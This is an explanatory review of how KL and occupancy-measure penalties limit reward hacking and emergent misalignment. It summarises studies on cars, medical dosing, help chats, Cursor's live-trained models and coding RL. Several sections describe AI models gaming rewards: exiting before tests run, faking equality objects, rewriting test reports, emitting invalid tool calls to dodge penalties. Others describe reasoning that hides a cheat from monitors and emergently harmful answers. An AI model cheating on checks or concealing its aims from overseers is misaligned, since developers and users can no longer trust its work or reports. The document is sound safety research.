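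Other methods estimate the likelihood of behavior too rare for ordinary tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, and extrapolate from the highest values to up to a thousand times more queries. Such a forecast presumably holds only while customers send similar messages, and their messages change when the network fails. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, search step by step for increasingly extreme responses, and multiply the probabilities of the steps to estimate how rare the final behavior is. They need as few as 200 queries, but their probabilities apply to artificially generated prompts rather than real use, and they tested only overlong and repetitive answers.

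Even without a Bayesian imitator, the phone company could borrow the idea of asking for help. When chats concern something that release tests didn't cover, it could route them to staff and leave them out of training until testers have checked the model's answers. An outage is easy to notice because many customers mention it at once. The millionth message or the first day of a new year would be harder to catch, because the messages themselves can look ordinary.

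## Small changes in actions that lead to large changes in outcomes

A KL penalty compares how often two policies take each action, without accounting for what the action leads to. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this weakness with a self-driving car on a coastal highway beside a cliff. The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road, while the proxy reward is higher for a quick arrival.

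Suppose the car makes ten steering decisions a second, and the reference swerves toward the cliff once in a billion decisions. The car then goes over the edge on about 1 in 28,000 one-hour trips. If training raises the chance of a swerve to 1 in 10,000 decisions, the KL is about 0.001 nats per decision, but the car goes over the edge on 97% of these trips.

A large KL can also be harmless. If the vetted help chat opens 99% of its replies with "Hello" and 1% with "Hi", a policy that always opens with "Hi" has a KL of 4.6 nats, but no customer is worse off.

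Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments, a policy with an arbitrarily small average KL per step can lose almost all the true reward, while every optimal policy needs an arbitrarily large average KL. In such an environment, no limit on the average KL can both prevent that loss and allow an optimal policy.

Averaging over steps causes part of the problem. By the chain rule, the KLs of single decisions add up to about 10 nats over the car's trip. A limit on this sum would catch the swerve, but it would also restrict harmless changes in steering, because their KLs add up over 36,000 decisions too.

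### Where a policy spends its time

The proposed alternative is to compare the situations that policies end up in. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each situation, or state, taking each action:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\big(P_0 + \gamma P_1 + \gamma^2 P_2 + \cdots\big).$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. A simpler version records only the states.

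If every moment of the car's hour counts equally, the share of time spent at the bottom of the cliff rises from about 0.002% to 73%. The KL between the two occupancy measures is then at least 7.4 nats, which makes the crash easy to detect.

The difference in occupancy between two policies also limits how much their average rewards can differ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average rewards differ by at most the sum of $|\mu_\pi - \mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|$ over all states and actions. This holds even for a true reward that nobody has written down. The corresponding bound for action probabilities is looser by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99.

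### A correlation that breaks

Laidlaw and colleagues later retitled their paper *Correlated Proxies* and added a definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward is $r$-correlated with the true reward if their correlation is $r > 0$ over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference. In the help chat, this happens if silence no longer correlates with working phones once the hotline reply becomes dominant.

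Their Theorem 5.1 gives a lower bound on the change in true reward:

$$G_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Here $G_{\text{true}}$ is the policy's gain in average true reward over the reference, measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference. $G_{\text{proxy}}$ is the gain in proxy reward, measured the same way. The square root is a penalty, which disappears if the proxy is perfect ($r = 1$). It grows with the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures,

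$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}.$$

The proof rescales both rewards to have average 0 and variance 1 under the reference. The part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward then has variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy shifts the average of any quantity by at most that quantity's standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

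With $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the penalty is 0.6. A proxy gain of 1 standard deviation then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5, while a proxy gain of 0.5 allows a small true loss. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tightens the bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. With a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain rises to 0.8.

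The theorem requires the correlation $r$ only under the reference policy, so a company with a vetted checkpoint could estimate it by calling customers while that model is still answering. But if a PIN leak lowers the true reward by 1,000 times its ordinary standard deviation, one leak per million replies adds as much to the variance as everything else combined. An audit of a few thousand calls would miss such a leak, and the company would underestimate the possible loss.

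The guarantee can also be too conservative to use. Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. Something similar could happen in the help chat, where silence may vary mostly with the customer's problem, which no reply changes. Even a real improvement may then bring too small a gain to outweigh the penalty.

No penalty on action probabilities can offer such a guarantee in general. Theorem A.5 covers a broad family of divergences, including KL, at any strength. For each penalty, it constructs an environment where the penalized objective rises while true reward falls. In this environment, the reference policy has a small probability per step of leaving a good state for a bad one, and the other policy doubles that probability. If the probabilities are 1% and 2%, the KL is only 0.004 nats per step in the good state,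 but the share of time spent in that state falls from one-half to one-third. Because the environment depends on the penalty, a stronger penalty might still work in any particular case.

### Why chi-squared is stricter on rare acts

Chi-squared divides each squared change in probability by the reference's probability, so a change of the same size counts for much more when the event was rare under the reference. If the probability of a PIN leak rises from one in a million to 1 in 100, the main term is about $0.01^2/0.000001 = 100$. The theorem uses the square root of chi-squared, shown in the last column.

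| Change in the help chat | KL | χ² | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN leaks rise from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.082 nats | 100 | 10 |
| The correct roaming price rises from 1% to 50% | 1.61 nats | 24 | 4.9 |
| Hotline replies rise from 10% to 50% | 0.51 nats | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Chi-squared, like order-2 Rényi divergence, ranks the leak as the largest of these changes, while KL ranks it as the smallest. Careful vetting is also more effective under a fixed limit on chi-squared, because the largest possible rise in a rare act's probability is proportional to the square root of its probability under the reference. Making the act a thousand times rarer under the reference therefore lowers that maximum about 32-fold, compared with 2.4-fold in the earlier example with a KL budget of 0.001 nats.

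Kwa and colleagues proved that when rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can make large gains in reward with almost no KL divergence. They point out that this weakness remains when the KL is between occupancy measures instead of action distributions. Chi-squared divergence avoids it as long as the proxy reward has finite variance.

### Tests in simulated environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulations with known reward hacks. In the traffic simulation, the policy controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The true reward favors short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. The hack is to stop a car on the ramp permanently so that highway traffic never has to slow down. In the glucose simulation, the policy doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy measures the cost of treatment instead of the health risk. In the pandemic simulation,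 the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. The reference policies imitate existing strategies, such as a standard model of human driving.

The table shows median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Higher (less negative) values are better. The results for each penalty are from the strength that gave the highest true reward.

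| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| No penalty | −57.4 | −599 | −29.6 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| KL between occupancy measures | −1.25 | −48.9 | −10.24 |
| χ² between occupancy measures | −1.15 | −47.5 | −10.68 |

The action penalty worked well in traffic, but in the other two simulations it did no better than staying close to the reference. The occupancy penalties improved on the reference in all three. They had a slight advantage in the comparison because the table shows the better of their two versions, with and without actions.

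A developer can't choose the penalty's strength by true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tried a rule based only on the divergence, choosing the strength at which it drops most compared with a slightly weaker penalty. With this rule, the action KL penalty failed badly, at −55.1 in traffic, −460 in glucose and −23.1 in the pandemic, compared with −1.25, −182 and −11.9 for the KL penalty on states and actions. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the rule's results as close to the best, but in glucose the policy was still far worse than the reference.

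Occupancy KL was also better than action KL at detecting reward hacking. Given one stretch of training with reward hacking and one without, the stretch with hacking had the higher occupancy KL 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the environment, and the higher action KL 79% to 98% of the time.

In a fourth environment, a robot waters tomatoes on a small grid, and standing at a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered. The robot earned a true reward of 6.3 with the best action KL penalty and 9.2 with the best occupancy χ² penalty.

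A fifth test trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model. The two kinds of divergence are the same for single replies, so the test compared only KL with chi-squared. GPT-4o-mini picked the chi-squared models over the starting model 52% to 54% of the time across five runs. The range for KL was 12% to 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking.

However, this is weak evidence against the usual KL penalty. The KL term is added to the loss in the form of GRPO's $k_3$ estimate, so by Tang and Munos's result its gradient is that of forward KL. By the same calculation, the gradient of the chi-squared term is the gradient of forward KL plus half the gradient of chi-squared.

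### Estimating occupancy with a discriminator

Nobody can list every situation a car or a patient might be in, so the method estimates the divergence with a second network, called a discriminator. It learns to tell the learned policy's states and actions from the reference's. With perfect training, its output for each pair is

$$d(s,a) = \ln\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}.$$

The average of $d$ over the learned policy's behavior gives the KL divergence, and the average of $e^d - 1$ gives the chi-squared divergence. Training subtracts a multiple of one of these divergences from the proxy reward, updates the policy, and then updates the discriminator on new data.

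This works poorly for rare acts. If PIN leaks have risen to 1 in 100, a sample of 10,000 replies from each policy contains about 100 leaks from the learned policy and almost certainly none from the reference. The discriminator can learn that leaks come from the learned policy, but the samples are too small to show whether leaks are 10,000 times or a million times as common as before, so its estimate depends on details such as how long it trains.

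Liu and colleagues found this problem in practice. The original method updated the discriminator only a few times per round, and the resulting policies visited states and actions that the reference never did. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced such visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the discriminator detected none, but the researchers warn that it may have missed them. They consider rare and unseen states an open problem.

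The discriminator's average error also provably shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, apart from a constant, so halving the part that shrinks can take 16 times as many samples. But the average is over the reference's behavior, so a discriminator that completely missed the rise in PIN leaks would have an average error of only about 0.01.

The measures that keep training stable also weaken the penalty for rare acts. Laidlaw and colleagues cap how much the discriminator can subtract from any single reward. When they estimate chi-squared, they also discard the highest and lowest 1% of values. If 1% of replies leak a PIN, this trimming removes essentially all the leaks, and the estimate falls from 100 to about zero. Each leak still loses some reward during training, but a developer monitoring the estimate would see almost no change.

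### Natural sentences and long-term plans

A participant in an online forum argued that a KL penalty works mostly sentence by sentence. In this view, it prevents gibberish but hardly limits a model's long-term plans, so the model could write long, natural paragraphs that lead up to blatant reward hacking.

The chain rule supports part of this argument. If the reference pursues some harmful plan in one of a million episodes, a policy that always pursues it, with the wording the reference would use, has a KL of 13.8 nats per episode, the same as a policy that always leaks the PIN. The divergence arises where the policy commits to the plan, and later sentences that follow naturally from the plan add nothing. Averaged over a thousand tokens, the KL is only 0.014 nats per token, whereas the gibberish that Kwa and colleagues found by searching for high rewards would add about 10 nats per token.

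A KL budget for the whole episode limits a plan in the same way it limits a single act, so the argument goes too far if it means that KL does not limit plans. The limit is loose for plans because a plan needs only a few unlikely choices, and averaging the KL per token obscures even those.

Reinforcement learning seems to concentrate its changes in this way. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared language models before and after training with verifiable rewards. Performance differed significantly, but next-token probabilities were almost the same at more than 80% of token positions in many cases, and at up to 98% in some, even without a KL penalty. If the KL divergence were 0.5 nats at 2% of positions and zero at the rest, the average would be 0.01 nats per token.

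Switching to occupancy measures would not help here. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for a language model writing text, the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of the token KLs, because each state is the text so far and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. Their lemma assumes that nothing random happens between tokens, but the equality also holds for a conversation if the state includes the full transcript, because the probabilities of the customers' replies are the same under both policies and cancel out.

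Occupancy measures become useful for a help chat if the company describes states more coarsely, for example by whether an account is locked or a phone works, so that "Hello" and "Hi" lead to the same state. By the data-processing inequality, the KL between these coarser measures can't exceed the discounted sum of token KLs. Coarser states therefore allow more harmless changes in wording, but limiting rare outcomes more strictly would require a divergence such as chi-squared.

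### Repairing the reward instead

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* that any divergence penalty needs either a good reference policy or a good proxy reward to get near-optimal results. If both are poor, a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the poor reference, and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy.

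Their method keeps the proxy reward and learns a correction to it. In each round, people compare the learned policy's behavior with the reference policy's and say which they prefer. The method fits the correction so that the corrected reward matches these preferences. Two further terms keep the correction near zero wherever the proxy already ranked the pair correctly, and favor lowering the reward of the worse behavior over raising that of the better one. In the help chat, staff could compare conversations from the learned policy with ones from the vetted checkpoint, and the correction would lower the reward for hotline replies.

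Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested reward repair in the traffic, glucose, pandemic and tomato environments, using a harder tomato layout and preferences simulated from the true reward. By the end, reward repair matched or beat every alternative, including the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties, and it improved on the reference in all four environments. It did so even with a randomly initialized reference, because the reference only has to provide a useful contrast.

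In the glucose simulation, however, training longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse. A company that never stops training would have to keep collecting comparisons. Some of them would have to include the rare act, which randomly chosen pairs would usually miss.

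## Tests of KL penalties against broad misalignment from narrow training

Training can also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer coding requests with code that contained hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, in some cases suggesting self-harm or making racist remarks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Data that looks much more innocent, such as harmless reward hacks or unpopular tastes in art, can cause it too.

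A help chat model trained only on customer silence learns from a similarly narrow signal. If that training taught it to dismiss customers, the same change in its weights might also make it less honest about contracts, even though no reward favored dishonesty. A KL penalty applied to ordinary chats could prevent this only if it also limits changes elsewhere. Most tests of this idea have used supervised fine-tuning, so there is less evidence for reinforcement learning.

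### Fine-tuning on harmful advice

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of defenses. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets, each with about 6,000 subtly harmful answers to innocent requests. One contained insecure code, and the others bad legal, medical and security advice. The models then answered eight general questions, each in three formats. Another language model graded the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was harmful but coherent.

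The KL penalty compared the model's next-token probabilities with the original model's at each position in the fine-tuning data. It never used the general questions. The study tested it against four other kinds of defense:

- LDIFS penalizes changes in the network's internal activations instead of its outputs.
- Persona vectors add an "evil" direction to those activations during training, which leaves the weights less reason to move that way themselves.
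- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant and drops the instruction afterwards.
- Interleaving mixes in general instruction-following examples, here 5% extra. A refined version, Interleaving++, picks non-refusing examples that misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does.

The table averages the 7-billion-parameter results over the four datasets.

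| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Misaligned, training topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| No defense | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty (λ = 0.1) | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
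| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The KL penalty reduced general misalignment by more than 90% on every dataset, and by 86% to 100% in the larger model. This is encouraging for penalizing KL toward a vetted checkpoint, because the penalty limited changes even on questions where nobody measured KL. Its effect spread to those questions through the same shared weights that let bad behavior spread. However, the remaining misalignment rate of 1.6% is still about 20 times the original model's, and the eight test questions don't cover rare situations such as a call from a hospital.

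Some of the protection came from the model learning less of the narrow behavior it was trained on. Harmful answers on the training topic fell by almost half, which Kaczér and colleagues count as a drawback because a good defense should let customers teach a model unusual behavior within one area. With the medical data, λ = 0.03 left bad medical advice unchanged at about 52% and cut general misalignment from 19.8% to 10.3%. At λ = 0.1 the two rates were 35.8% and 1.6%, and at λ = 0.3 they were 6.6% and zero. General misalignment therefore fell at a weaker penalty than the narrow behavior did, but no setting eliminated it while leaving the narrow behavior intact.

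### Tasks the penalty blocked

To find out what else the penalty prevents, Kaczér and colleagues built OpSwap, a set of algebra problems in which the operators change meaning. In one version, a plus sign means multiplication, so 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with changed meanings. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% to 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did no harm on problems with the usual meanings.

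This failure resembles the case of the outdated roaming price, since the original model almost never gives the right answer. But the failure is more complete than the loss formula suggests. If the original model gave the new answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, the trained model would minimize the loss at λ = 0.1 by putting about 97% of its probability on that answer. Training may have stalled before reaching that point, or the code may weight KL more heavily than the formula does. Each OpSwap score also comes from a single run.

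A more realistic task gave a different result. The model had to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, by finding the answers in a passage. It scored zero before training, 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 44.6% after fine-tuning with the KL penalty. New knowledge may be easier to learn under a penalty when, unlike a corrected price, it doesn't contradict an answer the model already gives with high confidence.

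The study's only reinforcement-learning test used school math problems and measured KL on those problems. A 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with β = 0.1, but fell to 61% with β = 1. The test measured only how well the model learned the math, so it provides no evidence on whether the penalty prevents misalignment in reinforcement learning. It does provide evidence against persona vectors, which did well in supervised fine-tuning but kept the model from improving in this test.

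### When the penalty stops

*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers an explanation for why the bad behavior spreads. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment in one area, and it is more stable. A KL penalty can keep the misalignment narrow, but it becomes general again after a little more training without the penalty.

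Applying a KL penalty once is therefore not enough for a system that keeps learning. Suppose the help chat picks up a bad habit on billing questions, but the penalty keeps it from spreading, so tests on other topics look fine. If a developer then turns the penalty off for a quick update, or resets the reference to the latest checkpoint, the habit could spread during that update. The company would have to repeat its broad tests after any such change, even if the new training data looks harmless.

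### A penalty on harmless examples

A developer can also choose the prompts on which to measure KL. In *Selective Generalization* (July 2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to preserve its other behavior using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. One method mixed these examples into the training data. Another penalized KL from the original model on the examples instead of training the model to imitate them.

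Mixing in the harmless examples did not help, and it made the answers to general questions slightly worse. Giving those examples more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty tied with a method that trains on pairs of good and bad answers for the best trade-off among the seven methods tested. Azarbal and colleagues add that another group independently found the same advantage of KL over mixing on the same medical data.

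Mixing trains the model to copy 300 particular answers, including any flaws in them, and the model can learn to do this without staying aligned elsewhere. The KL penalty trains the model to keep all its next-token probabilities on that text close to their original values, whether or not the written answers are good. This provides much more information per example.

This result seems to conflict with that of Kaczér and colleagues, who found that mixing worked well. The amount of data was about the same, since 5% of their training set is roughly 270 examples, so the kind of data probably made the difference. Azarbal and colleagues also found that mixing in a more diverse set of safety examples worked better. Neither study tested a KL penalty on the carefully selected examples from Interleaving++, which would be the most useful comparison for a vetted checkpoint.

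The choice of examples also limits the KL penalty. In a second experiment, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which users who proposed an answer were always right. The model became better at math but also more sycophantic, confirming users' wrong answers about math, capital cities and medicine. The available counterexamples were conversations in which an assistant corrected users about capital cities. A KL penalty on them looked promising, although results varied widely across six runs. However, sycophancy about greatest common divisors fell only when the counterexamples were also about greatest common divisors. A phone company that stored release-test conversations about billing should therefore not expect a penalty on them to protect answers to hospital callers.

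*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment depends heavily on superficial features of the data. A few aligned examples seemed to remove it almost at once, mostly because the answers differed in length. With lengths matched, the same models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Comparisons between mixing and KL penalties could contain similar artifacts, because mixing adds new answers with their own typical length and a penalty toward the original model doesn't.

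A developer can also limit KL on chosen prompts without a penalty. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) selects training examples whose combined update should keep forward KL on those prompts within a set limit.

### Drift from ordinary tasks

Most companies won't train on harmful advice, so it matters whether harmless tasks cause drift too. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on math or programming, then measured 15 aspects of behavior, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy and acceptance of shutdown.

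Supervised fine-tuning moved these measures by an average of 5.0 percentage points, improving them about as often as it worsened them. Adding a KL penalty measured on the math and programming prompts reduced the drift. The table covers two of the models. A result counts as shifted if a statistical test with a 5-point margin found a clear change.

| KL coefficient β | Average drift | Shifted results, out of 112 |
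|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 points | 32 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 points | 33 |
| 0.1 | 3.8 points | 27 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 points | 13 |

Even the strongest penalty left half of the drift. It also reversed improvements along with damage, as expected of a penalty that measures how far the model has moved but not in which direction. Stopping training early was a poor substitute, because substantial drift could appear by the time the model had learned the task.

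Reinforcement learning caused much less drift, 1.5 points on average. Elcock and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning as KL-anchored, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of training on the model's own answers. In the earlier studies of forgetting, training on the model's own answers alone gave most of the benefit. The training here also rewarded correct solutions to math and programming problems, so the low drift is little evidence about what happens when a model can earn the reward by cheating.

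### Reinforcement learning on tests a model can cheat

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments then misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It used two Olmo models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion.

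The models trained on programming problems that they could rarely solve. Each environment also accepted three cheats. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that compares as equal to everything, or rewrite the test report. In the first version of the experiment, the prompt described the cheats and included an instruction not to use them. In the second, the prompt left them out, but the model had first trained on about 70,000 artificial documents that described them. The KL penalty applied to both the reasoning and the code that the model wrote for these problems.

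In the prompted version, all four models learned to cheat under most of the penalty strengths tested (β = 0, 0.005 and 0.02). This is unsurprising because the penalty was small compared with the 4 points of reward for passing the tests. At β = 0.02, raising the probability of a cheat from one in a million to certainty would add 13.8 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of about 0.28 points if we ignore how the algorithm rescales rewards. In the version with documents, which used no penalty, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did.

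Broad misalignment was much less consistent. The table shows some of the most misaligned runs, with their results on the two tests that produced most of the bad behavior.

| Model and version | β | Overall score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 0 | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 0.02 | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 0 | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
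| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 0 | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, documents | 0 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B, documents | 0 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |

The overall scores equal the sum of four test results divided by six, so two tests that the researchers dropped apparently still count as zeros. Dividing by four would raise every score by 50% without changing the comparisons.

The first two rows are weak evidence that the penalty made no difference, because the 7-billion-parameter model had not learned to cheat from the prompt with β = 0, as the researchers confirmed to a reader. For Olmo 32B, the highest score in a separate set of runs was 8.6% without a penalty, and the same style of prompt gave 4.4% at β = 0.1. Lower penalties also led to more consistent cheating, so the difference may partly come from less cheating at β = 0.1. Golechha and colleagues generally saw more misalignment without the penalty,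 and their explanation involves the models' written reasoning.

### Cheating that disappears from the reasoning

A developer who reads a model's written reasoning may notice bad intentions. Without a KL penalty, Olmo 32B described the cheat in its reasoning and then used it. With a penalty of β = 0.02, it learned to cheat just as well, but it reasoned through the programming problem as if it meant to solve it and then wrote code that cheated, even though the prompt explicitly required the reasoning to match the answer. Golechha and colleagues call such reasoning unfaithful. At first they reported the link to the KL penalty cautiously because they had compared only a few runs.

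A follow-up by UK AISI in June 2026 repeated the comparison with three random seeds for Olmo 32B, and reasoning was consistently less faithful in the runs with a KL penalty. A Qwen model of similar size reasoned unfaithfully about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% of the time with it. The penalty made up only 2% to 3% of the total loss.

UK AISI's leading explanation is that these cheats are simple enough for the model to use without reasoning about them. Describing the cheat then earns no extra reward, and the penalty pulls the reasoning back toward what the original model would have written. Two further experiments fit this account. Applying the penalty only to the code reduced unfaithful reasoning to about half of cases, and a small deduction for unfaithful reasoning removed it almost entirely. But UK AISI warns that rewarding faithful-looking reasoning could teach a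 model to satisfy the judge rather than reason faithfully.

By the chain rule, the KL of a whole episode is the KL of the reasoning plus the expected KL of the actions given that reasoning. Suppose the original model plans a cheat in its reasoning once in 10,000 attempts and carries out half of those plans, but cheats only once in 10 million attempts after honest reasoning. A model that always plans the cheat openly and then carries it out has a KL of 9.9 nats from the original. A model that always reasons honestly and then cheats has a KL of 16.1 nats, so a penalty on the whole episode would favor the model that plans openly.

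However, UK AISI used a penalty like GRPO's, which ignores an early token's effect on later divergence. In the example, the penalty on the reasoning would count the 9.2 nats for mentioning the plan, but not the much larger divergence in the code caused by leaving the plan out. A correctly computed penalty might therefore lead the model to hide less. Nobody has reported testing this, though the test would take little compute.

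Models that reasoned faithfully showed about three times as much misalignment on the other tests as models that didn't, whether they were trained without a penalty or with both a penalty and a deduction for unfaithful reasoning. Staying close to the reference was therefore not enough to keep misalignment low. One possible explanation is that a model learns something more general when it reasons about cheating than when it memorizes a trick without such reasoning. Golechha and colleagues point out another possibility, that misalignment is harder to detect in a model that doesn't write down its aims. In that case, the penalty would have made the model look less misaligned than it was.

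A reader who experimented with one of the released models found evidence that it had memorized the trick. When the reader deleted the model's reasoning, it still cheated all 20 times, although it could no longer seriously attempt the problem.

The penalty keeps the model's reasoning similar to the text that testers approved, so a monitor that reads the reasoning is likely to find nothing wrong even when the model misbehaves. A company with a vetted checkpoint would do better to check the model's actions directly, for example by searching the help chat's replies for account PINs.

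### Cheating without broad misalignment

A different group later trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B with reinforcement learning alone, without a KL penalty or earlier training on documents about cheating. They used a wide range of coding environments, in which no single trick worked everywhere. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated more often in some environments they had never seen. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

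Yet neither model became broadly misaligned. Scores on the six tests from Anthropic's experiment stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training. The researchers also told a model during training that cheating was terrible, hoping that its disobedience would spread to other behavior, but this made no difference. Supervised fine-tuning on harmful data did make both models broadly misaligned. The researchers suspect that their models learned a set of tricks, most of them specific to programming, rather than a new character.

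Because broad misalignment stayed low without any penalty, a low score in a penalized run is not evidence that the penalty worked. A fair test would compare runs that cheat equally often with and without the penalty, over several seeds, and judge the models by their actions as well as their reasoning. The same experiment also suggests that, even if training never makes the help chat malicious, a model that learns to send billing customers to the hotline could start sending people with stolen phones there, because that trick works in those chats too.

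## Learning from live users at Cursor and in simulated feedback experiments

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains models on how its customers respond and sends them the updated models within hours. Its researchers have described two cases of reward hacking by a model that customers were using at the time.

### Rewards from accepted and rejected code

Cursor first used this method to train Tab, a small model that suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$. The best policy shows nothing when $p$ is below 25%.

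Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect data for the next training step. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the benefit came mostly from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

Composer is a much larger model that works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described its training on live use, which they call real-time RL:

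1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users, and software in the editor records how they respond.
2. Data pipelines turn these responses, drawn from billions of tokens of use, into rewards.
3. Training calculates an update to all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the updated model on its evaluation suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' work, and looks for significant regressions.
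5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

One cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues consider this important because older data would increase the risk of overoptimization. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that these updates are very large steps. Cursor first trains the model in simulated coding environments, because users would abandon a bad model and give no feedback. A simulation also lets the model attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the results, while with a real user it gets only one attempt. Cassano declined to describe the reward signal.

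Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different models. With real-time RL, edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error. The first two measures are also plausibly part of the reward. If so, their improvement is evidence that the proxy improved, but weaker evidence that the code did.

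### Two ways to avoid a bad score

The first hack exploited a data-cleaning rule. Composer uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer learned to write invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid commands and treating them as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

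They describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce them without the model planning anything. In simple policy-gradient training, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. On a hard task, each failed attempt lowers the probability of making a valid attempt. Since the probabilities must sum to one, broken calls become more likely even though they never earned a reward.

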